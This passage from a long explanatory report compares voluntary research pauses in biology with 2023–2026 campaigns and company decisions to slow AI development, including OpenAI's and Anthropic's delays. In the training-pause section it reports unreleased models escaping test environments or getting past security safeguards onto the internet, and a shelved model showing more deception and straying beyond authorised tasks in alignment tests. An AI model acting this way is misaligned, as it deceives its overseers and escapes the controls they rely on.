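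The comparison is only weak evidence that people accept a halt if they call it themselves. Researchers who would have hated the 2012 pause did not have to sign the letter. Those who did sign may have done so partly to avoid stricter outside rules, which would make the pause less voluntary. The pause was also much less demanding, at least until it was extended from 60 days to a year.

Scientists were divided over the 2014 pause, too. The Cambridge Working Group had asked for something similar, but few of its members did the experiments it wanted to stop. A virologist could reasonably think that these critics had little to lose from a halt. The critics could answer that flu researchers were risking the lives of people who had not agreed to it, and that those with the most to lose from a halt should not decide whether one was necessary. Sullivan had avoided this problem in 1976 by appointing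 people from neither side.

### American policy since May 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and to produce a new policy within 120 days, but the policy took more than 14 months.

The suspension caused a dispute inside NIH almost immediately. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed the projects that might be covered, but removed those they judged not dangerous. NIH's leaders called this inappropriate and told them to submit the whole list for a pause, according to a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report, says 40 projects stopped, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is an odd target for a measure aimed at catastrophic outbreaks.

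The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which finally appeared in July 2026, replaces the old lists of pathogens with seven outcomes, such as making an organism more transmissible or helping it resist treatment. It bans federal funding for research on any biological agent if the research has a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences". An independent body will review projects that might meet this definition. Researchers who find that an experiment may have come to meet it must stop and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise the problem can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

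Scientists cannot easily tell in advance what the policy bans. The government states that some research should not take place "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition calls for weighing possible medical benefits against the harm. With five years of funding at stake, a cautious scientist may avoid an experiment that the reviewers would have allowed.

Lipsitch had long wanted stricter oversight, which made him one of the scientists most likely to support the policy, but he worried that it could turn out to be either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought its purpose was to discourage all research on infectious diseases. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology warned that the country would be less able to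 respond to outbreaks.

The policy is less secretive than the old committee was. The new reviewers must disclose their names and report publicly every year, and the government encourages universities to put local residents on their own review boards. But the projects suspended in 2025 must wait until agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up the reviews. The policy's deadlines for the guidance, 120 and 180 days, fall in November 2026 and January 2027. Officials who missed the first set of deadlines faced no consequences, while the researchers kept waiting.

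### Heritable genome editing

A person whose DNA was changed as an embryo can pass the changes to their children. By 2015 the gene-editing technique CRISPR had made such changes much easier, and in March of that year two groups of scientists published warnings. Edward Lanphier and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, called for a voluntary moratorium. In *Science*, a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, another signer of the 1974 letter, asked scientists not to use the technique to produce babies while discussion continued.

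In December the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start such a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus". They did not call this a moratorium or explain how anyone would measure consensus or who would declare that it had been reached. Berg, by contrast, had promised a meeting in his letter. In 2017 the US National Academies said in a report that trials might one day be permissible under strict conditions, which some readers took as a softer position.

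In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Doctors already had safe ways to protect the twins from infection at birth. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, including more than 100 in China who signed a joint statement. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and found that he had forged ethical review documents.

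Nearly all scientists seem to have respected the restraint they agreed on in 2015, but a single exception was enough to defeat it, which is another example of the unilateralist's curse. If each of ten laboratories has a 1% chance of ignoring a voluntary halt, the chance that at least one does so is about 10%. With 500 laboratories, it is over 99%. Recombinant DNA research in 1974 was closer to the first case, and CRISPR research is closer to the second.

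Colleagues could also have done more. Several American scientists knew something about He Jiankui's plans, and some advised him against going ahead, but none made them public. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy months before the announcement and told him privately that he disapproved. Researchers had not agreed on whom to tell if somebody broke the limits they had set. Binding rules might not have been enough either. Chinese guidelines already prohibited implanting edited embryos, though they carried no clear penalties.

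In March 2019 Eric Lander and 17 colleagues, including Berg, proposed a more precise halt in *Nature*. Countries would agree not to let anyone create babies from edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and found broad agreement among its own people. Research on embryos not meant for implantation could continue.

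The proposed moratorium addressed the vagueness about consensus by letting each country decide for itself. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, preferred strict regulation and objected that a moratorium would last indefinitely, with no route to responsible use. The fixed period was meant to answer that objection, but governments never adopted the plan. Many countries already had laws against human germline modification, which is partly why the 2023 letter calling for an AI pause could cite it as a precedent. In 2025 three gene and cell therapy organisations called for another ten years of restraint.

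### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids to build proteins and right-handed sugars in DNA. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. Chemists can already make mirror versions of some proteins, which might be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down more slowly. The same property could make a whole mirror bacterium dangerous, since immune systems might not recognise it and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it.

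A 1992 letter in *Science*, quoted in Smith's *Opening remarks* for a workshop (2025), had already urged the "synthesizers of life" to consider this danger before they started. Several researchers, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, still worked towards creating a mirror cell but later decided against it.

Advice from people in other fields changed their minds. They and others gathered dozens of experts, including immunologists, ecologists and two Nobel laureates, who studied the risks for months, according to Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*. In December 2024, 38 of them published a warning in *Science* along with a 299-page technical report. They could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large fraction of plants and animals, including people. They argued that nobody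 should create one without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders should not pay for attempts, but they did not ask chemists to stop making mirror proteins.

The warning was more credible because some of its authors were giving up their own goal, as Cohen and Boyer had done in 1974. It also came early. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that some scientists think mirror organisms are more than ten years away, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* says the authors know of nobody still trying to make one. Hardly anybody had a career or a product to lose, so the lack of strong opposition does not show that a later halt would go as smoothly.

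The authors then organised further discussions. Scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September, and the US National Academies held a workshop the same month. These meetings brought in many more specialists, but none was a jury of laypeople like the one in Cambridge. ECOticias reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and that two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have refused to pay for such work.

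The main disagreement is over how much of the research that could lead to mirror bacteria should stop. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to make proteins, would help chemists produce mirror drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. *Mirror Life* (2025) describes the debate over where to draw the line and cites an article in *Nature* by Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image enzymes, on whether research on mirror molecules should stop. A ban on making mirror ribosomes would take something away from chemists like Zhu, who would lose almost nothing from a ban on mirror bacteria alone.

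In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, BBC Science Focus reports. A July 2026 U.S. policy bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms, but it does not cover private money or laboratories in other countries, and no government has passed a law specifically against creating them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments, followed by stronger government action. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recommend that the United States start work on legislation and treaties alongside these voluntary measures, because laws and treaties take so long to complete.

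## Campaigns and company decisions to slow AI development

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the first widely supported call to halt AI research. The signers asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Most signers did not run the laboratories that would have to stop, whereas the biologists who called for a halt to some recombinant DNA research in 1974 were giving up experiments of their own.

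### The 2023 letter

The signers wanted a pause that included "all key actors" and that outsiders could verify. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside experts would check that laboratories followed them. Other AI research could continue. The signers cited the limits on human cloning and gain-of-function research as evidence that such restraint was possible.

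More than 1,000 people signed the letter within days, and over 30,000 eventually did. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. Some early signatures were false, including one in the name of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, who disagreed with it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for two decades, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for far too little. He argued in *Time* for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues objected that the signers worried about imagined future minds and neglected harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. LeCun and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, thought a pause would hold back useful progress, and Ng saw no realistic way to get one without government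 intervention. Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

Musk's signature also gave people a reason to doubt the motives behind the letter. He had registered a new AI company in Nevada that same month, and it would benefit if its rivals paused development.

No major laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. In April 2023 Altman said that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. In May Google said it was training Gemini, a model that would compete with GPT-4.

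A laboratory that stopped alone would have fallen behind the others, and the letter's signers could not guarantee that the others would stop too. As with Dworkin's limit on working hours, its managers could want a rule that bound everybody and still refuse to stop first. The letter did get people talking about the risks of AI, but ChatGPT, released four months earlier, was doing that anyway.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

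In October 2025 the same institute published a much shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signers included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, but also Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama; and Prince Harry.

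The 2023 signers called for a six-month pause but did not say how safe laboratories had to be before resuming, so a laboratory could have waited and then carried on without learning anything. The 2025 signers avoided this problem by setting conditions instead, but they did not say who would decide whether the conditions had been met. The organisers of the 2015 summit on genome editing had the same problem with "broad societal consensus". A sceptic could add that scientists may be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe until somebody has built something close to it.

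The 2025 version was probably easier to sign because nobody was using superintelligence yet, so a signer who relied on a chatbot at work had nothing to give up. But the statement did not specify which of its current experiments a laboratory should stop.

### What the polls measure

The 2025 signers could fairly claim that many Americans shared their concerns. Gallup, the Pew Research Center, NBC News and the Future of Life Institute itself have polled Americans about AI since the spring of 2025.

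| Poll | Sample | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 adults | 80%: keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 9%: develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules |
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 adults | 50%: more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI | 10%: more excited than concerned |
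| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | 64%: no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever | 5%: fast, unregulated development |
| NBC News, February–March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | 57%: the risks of AI outweigh its benefits | 34%: the benefits outweigh the risks |

Only Gallup asked people to weigh safety against speed, and its question was vague about what would be lost by going slower. The institute's 64% combines people who want to wait until superhuman AI is proven safe with people who never want it, and the institute was campaigning for a ban when it published the figure. Pew and NBC did not ask about slowing AI, and someone who thinks the risks outweigh the benefits may still want the United States to move faster than China.

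Poll results also depend on wording. In April 2023 YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause, and 69% supported one. The research group Rethink Priorities worded its question differently that spring and estimated support at 51%. Both figures are majorities, but the 18-point gap suggests that many people had no firm opinion.

### Why support may not become votes

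A majority can favour slowing AI without rewarding politicians who promise to do it. Suppose 70,000 voters in a district favour a slowdown and 10,000 oppose it. If 1% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would switch their vote over the issue, a candidate who backs a slowdown gains 700 votes and loses 1,000.

The campaign group Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and technology executives who wanted light regulation. Public First Action, which supports safety rules, received $20 million in February 2026 from Anthropic, itself an AI company.

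People are also reluctant to give up products they use. ChatGPT grew from about 700 million weekly users in August 2025 to 800 million that October, and many of them must have shared the worries that pollsters recorded. People can worry about AI and still use it without being hypocrites, because one person who quits loses something useful and does not noticeably slow AI development. But a law that took chatbots away from everyone might annoy people as the seat-belt interlock did, including millions of drivers who had nothing against safety.

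The US elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, provide mixed evidence on whether voters care about AI. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes them as "defined in part by a broad voter backlash" against AI, data centres and Silicon Valley's influence. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) finds that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it also reports that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while those favouring safety did well, which would be surprising if voters did not care.

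Voters may care about something other than slowing AI. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), candidates campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A voter who blocks a data centre because of electricity bills slows AI development a little, but might be happy for the company to build it in another state. The election did change who has the power to act. Johnson reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, had promised in September to make AI regulation a priority.

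### OpenAI's training pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

AI companies can slow down without a law requiring it. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) dates a delay to September, after a model got around security safeguards and onto the internet. These may be two accounts of the same pause.

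On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

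No law required OpenAI to apply these standards, and the company could have lowered them. Keeping to them set it back somewhat, because it missed a planned launch in a competitive market. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after the news. The short gap does not show whether OpenAI had fixed the underlying problem or had mainly taught the new model to pass the tests.

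Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was much easier for users to accept than withdrawing GPT-4o had been. Nobody outside OpenAI had built a work routine around the new model or become attached to its manner, and the existing models were still available. It also helped that the company could point to a test the model had failed, rather than a general worry about what it might do.

### Anthropic's first call to slow down

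Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slowdown before the company announced its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he argued that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and the industry manage the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls.

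Within hours, Altman, Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed Amodei's proposal to pace AI development (Parekh, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, 2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed it more cautiously (Goertzel, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, 2026). Altman said that a greater focus on safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American companies (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026). Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed, and the Trump administration dismissed the idea as a hoax.

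These allies came forward faster and were more powerful than any the 2023 signers had, but agreeing with an essay commits a company to very little. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the scholar David Karpf objected that the industry could not be trusted to restrain itself. He pointed out that Amodei was very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. He also rejected Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors, because the government can punish a bank that ignores its supervisors.

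### "Not a safe AI company"

The listing prompted the harshest attack on the company's reputation. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accused Anthropic of warning about AI that builds better versions of itself (recursive self-improvement) while racing to build it first. They said the company used its safety reputation to win over investors, employees and the public, and that it had weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that suited it. "Anthropic is not a safe AI company," they wrote, and they urged people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

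That last phrase comes close to calling Anthropic's strategy a coup. The signers were questioning the company's right to pursue the strategy at all, not just its judgment of the risks. Ngo predicted this kind of suspicion in 2024, when he wrote that outsiders judge safety advocates by how much power they gain.

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. They included Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who helped start a movement for faster AI development. People with such different views could agree that Anthropic did not deserve its reputation, but presumably not on what it should do instead. The number of signatures is therefore evidence of distrust, not of support for a slowdown.

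The organisers had one specific complaint that anyone could check. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. A company that has withdrawn one promise to stop will find it harder to get credit for the next.

On the day of Anthropic's listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from the company over safety. The company still raised a record sum of more than $81 billion from investors, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

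### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

Twelve days after the statement, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for a law on advanced AI and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily.

| What Anthropic changed | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|
| It delayed pretraining its next model | From November to January at least |
| It paused general release of new frontier models | Until its tools for detecting misuse improve |
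| It will not use a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable | The first 14 days after training |
| It moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and is moving over 100 more | Indefinitely, for those who have already moved |
| It gave METR and two other outside organisations employee-like access | No end date announced |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. Delaying it postpones a model that does not exist yet, while the pause on general release affects models that Anthropic has already trained. Several news reports confused the two. Johnson, for instance, described the six-week delay in pretraining as a delay in releasing the latest model.

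None of these steps is legally binding. According to Parekh, Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments. He wants the draft law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successor, and to let the government block both releases and internal training. Anthropic itself has adopted only a 14-day waiting period.

The essay was a better explanation than most. Amodei gave a start date, an earliest end date and a purpose, which was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). He said that no incident had caused the delay and that it would continue if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January. But he did not say what would satisfy the company, so outsiders can't tell whether it has met its own standard.

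### How people responded

Customers lost nothing they already had, because Anthropic's current models remained available during the delay (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Some customers may be waiting for a model that Anthropic has trained but not released, though it is hard to campaign for a product without knowing what it can do.

It is too early to tell how Anthropic's staff will take the changes. The people being moved include several senior leaders from the teams that make the models more capable, and some of them may have joined the company to do that work.

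Investors seemed pleased. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45. The week before, they had fallen below their offering price of $83. If the offering price corresponds to the $1.5 trillion valuation, the company's value rose by about $260 billion.

This does not prove that investors reward caution. They may have bought shares because of rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Nolan reports that the company had not confirmed the rumours and that some experts doubted them. Newly listed shares also tend to swing widely. The safest conclusion is that the announcement did not frighten investors away, whereas OpenAI's investors began pressing for Altman's return within days of his dismissal in 2023.

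OpenAI responded a few hours later with the essay *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, reports that they said OpenAI had taken a step similar to Anthropic's with its next flagship model. OpenAI's delay apparently came first, so it can't be credited to Anthropic.

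### Whether six weeks is long enough to matter

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, welcomed the essay but thought the delay itself would achieve very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length, though he thinks the model behind this figure slightly underestimates the postponement. Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research, so its staff can presumably keep improving their methods and make up most of the lost time when the run starts.

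The 14-day waiting period attracted less attention but could matter more. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic maintained it while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, and nobody can check them against past experience.

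Amodei replies that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate because the two measure different things. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay could use up almost half of its lead, even if it postpones dangerous AI by only a few days and so does little for anyone's safety.

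METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, even if the company lost six weeks, it would make about as much progress in a year as in 92 weeks at the old speed.

A better defence of the delay is that its value depends on what people do with the time. A LessWrong commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter long after January. Lifland also sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice for longer ones.

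Amodei and Lifland's deeper disagreement is about how much time is needed to reduce the risks. Amodei thinks the right choices can make them "very small", and that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

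Amodei and Lifland's group disagree about how a government should slow AI companies down. Amodei prefers to block models that pass certain levels of capability without better safeguards, because that gives companies a reason to improve them. Lifland's group prefers to cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research. A simple cap gives careful companies no advantage over careless ones, but a regulator can measure computing power more easily than it can judge whether safeguards are good enough, and companies would dispute every such judgement.

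### Whether the delay serves the company

Critics also suspect that Anthropic gave up less than it seemed to. A LessWrong commenter asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would use the computers for later stages of training, in which case the "delay" would be part of its normal cycle. Biologists faced a similar suspicion in 2012, when Fouchier and Kawaoka joined a pause in bird flu research after finishing the experiments that had caused the controversy.

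Other commenters replied that a fake pause would be a foolish risk, because too many employees would know, one would probably tell the press, and the company would lose much of its credibility for a small gain. This argument is reasonable against an outright lie, but it is weaker if Anthropic really had moved the date and had good business reasons for doing so, since employees would then have little to expose.

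The delay also suited Anthropic's public relations. It came 12 days after the "not a safe AI company" statement and a few weeks before the start of a new Congress that is likely to take up AI regulation. Amodei says the company acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The company may have decided on the delay before the statement appeared, so the timing doesn't show whether the criticism influenced the decision.

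Anthropic could accept that the delay helps the company and argue that it is meant to. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Companies are more likely to keep up safety measures that bring them recruits, customers or investors than measures that only cost them money. However, this strategy gives them no reason to adopt necessary measures that are unprofitable.

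In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) raises a different objection, that when Anthropic stays at the front to set an example, it also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence sooner. Mowshowitz thinks even the company's best practices are far from adequate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had earlier described the company as sometimes doing the right thing at substantial cost and at other times being "deeply disappointing".

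People usually defend a company's decision to stay in the race by comparing it with its rivals. One LessWrong commenter supposed that AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic leads and 60% if a rival does. On those figures, Anthropic would make things worse by stopping alone. The figures are only illustrative, and the managers of every laboratory can make the same argument for their own company. If they all do, they all keep racing, even if each would prefer a slowdown that bound everyone.

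Outside evaluators could settle some of this. METR and the others with employee-like access may be able to find out what Anthropic's computers did during the six weeks and whether the reassigned staff stopped working on capabilities. Anthropic would have to let them publish what they found, including anything embarrassing. Deutscher reports that Amodei thinks people will struggle to believe companies' safety claims without such evaluators.

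In January Anthropic will either start the training run or extend the delay. Starting on time could mean that safety work had gone well, or that the company had always planned to start then. An extension would be stronger evidence that the standard affects the company's decisions, particularly if a rival had released a better model by then. Nobody knows how investors would react to an extension, because so far they have seen only a short delay to a product that was not for sale.

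## Responding to organised opposition and repairing trust

So far nobody has organised to make Anthropic start its training run early. Decision-makers who do face organised opposition have roughly five choices.

| Choice | Main cost | When it makes most sense |
|---|---|---|
| Hold firm | People may leave or find ways around the decision | The danger remains, and the opponents cannot stop the decision from working |
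| Publish more evidence | Possible lawsuits, exposed sources and questions about the delay | The evidence is strong and people have not seen it |
| Amend the decision | Some of the danger remains | A narrower measure would remove most of the danger, as with the drugs that returned under restrictions |
| Submit to an independent review | Months of uncertainty and less control over the result | The two sides dispute the facts but could trust the same reviewer |
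| Reverse the decision | The danger returns, and opponents learn that protest works | New facts undermine the decision, or it can no longer achieve its purpose |

It is more useful to ask whether opponents have found a new fact than to count them. The seat-belt interlock and the saccharin ban showed that the number of opponents is a poor guide to which choice is right. If nurses can show that the replacement for a withdrawn pump has injured more patients than the old one did, the hospital should reconsider, even if only three nurses signed the letter.

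The decision-maker also needs to know whose refusal would stop the decision from working. OpenAI could retire GPT-4o without its users' cooperation, but Market Basket's stores ran short of food when about 2% of the workforce walked out.

Harm to third parties can be a reason for or against settling. A hospital strike hurts patients who have no part in the dispute, which is a reason to settle quickly. But reversing a decision that protects people who live near a dangerous laboratory would put them at risk, and they are unlikely to take part in the negotiations.

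Publishing more evidence is usually a sensible first step because it leaves the other choices open. It works less well after a delay, as Helen Dragas found at the University of Virginia.

OpenAI's directors reversed their decision within five days without publishing their evidence. By then, reversing was probably their best remaining option, even if they were right about Altman. Microsoft had offered to hire the whole staff, who could then have built the same kind of models under Altman with no nonprofit supervising them. The AI critic Marcus argues in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the directors showed their good faith by stepping down rather than letting the company dissolve.

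Decision-makers who reverse a decision under pressure should say that the pressure was the reason. If they pretend to have changed their minds about the danger, they will find it much harder to raise the same concern again.

### The WilmerHale review

The deal that ended the revolt at OpenAI was partly a compromise, because Altman returned without his board seat and accepted an investigation. Bret Taylor chaired the new board of three, and Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*. Taylor and Summers formed a committee to oversee the investigation, and in December OpenAI (2023) announced that they had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it.

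In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings. WilmerHale had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. It found that the old directors had acted within their "broad discretion" and that their public statement had accurately described their reasons. According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told reporters that the directors had acted in good faith. But WilmerHale also found that they had rushed, without giving key stakeholders notice, investigating fully or letting Altman answer their concerns.

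The best-known finding, that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", means only that the directors did not have to dismiss him. Few things oblige a board to dismiss a chief executive, and the finding leaves open whether the directors should have done so. Similarly, the finding about their public statement confirms that they believed Altman had not been candid with them, but not that they were right.

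WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. This is hard to reconcile with McCauley's later testimony. She confirmed that six incidents contributed to the decision, and three of them concerned safety reviews of new models. WilmerHale may have treated these three as complaints about honesty rather than about a dangerous product. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI published only the summary.

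The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation found that WilmerHale never wrote a full report, according to Tech Brew. Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* reports that six people involved told The New Yorker the review seemed designed to limit transparency, and that it ended without clear findings on the allegations about Altman's integrity. There may also have been an ordinary legal reason for caution. Musk first sued OpenAI about a week before the review ended, and his lawyers would have asked for any report.

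After the review, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and reinstated Altman as a director, less than four months after he had agreed to return to the company without a board seat. It also added three other directors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

### Departures and a public argument

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI, where they had led the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the company then closed the team. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, but Techzine reports that four employees told The New Yorker the team got only 1% to 2%. That October the company closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were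 for more capable AI.

Goldman (2024) contrasted these departures with the unity of the staff six months earlier. The failed dismissal preceded the departures but did not necessarily cause them. Products and safety research would have competed for computing power anyway because of ChatGPT's success, and Dario Amodei and several colleagues had left to found Anthropic years before the board acted.

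Later that May, Helen Toner gave her first long interview about the dismissal. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She said that he had an innocent explanation for each incident, but that the four directors eventually could not believe him.

She and McCauley had also written in *The Economist* that they stood by their decision and that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine, citing WilmerHale's finding about safety and saying that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues" (Kachwala, 2024, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*). Their experience is weak evidence of how candid he was with the previous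 board, because a chief executive who has just survived a dismissal for lack of candour has a strong reason to be candid with the next one.

They also addressed Toner's complaint that she had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) quotes them as saying that ChatGPT began as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. This may explain why nobody told the directors, but it does not contradict Toner's account.

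Toner also said that the startup investor Y Combinator had fired Altman, an allegation that appeared in Sutskever's memo too. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, replied that the firm had only asked Altman to choose between running it and running OpenAI.

### What the court decided

On 18 May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, so their verdict did not settle who had been right. Fortune (2026) gives the time limit as three years. Musk had sued in 2024, four years after his last contribution to OpenAI, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*.

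The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

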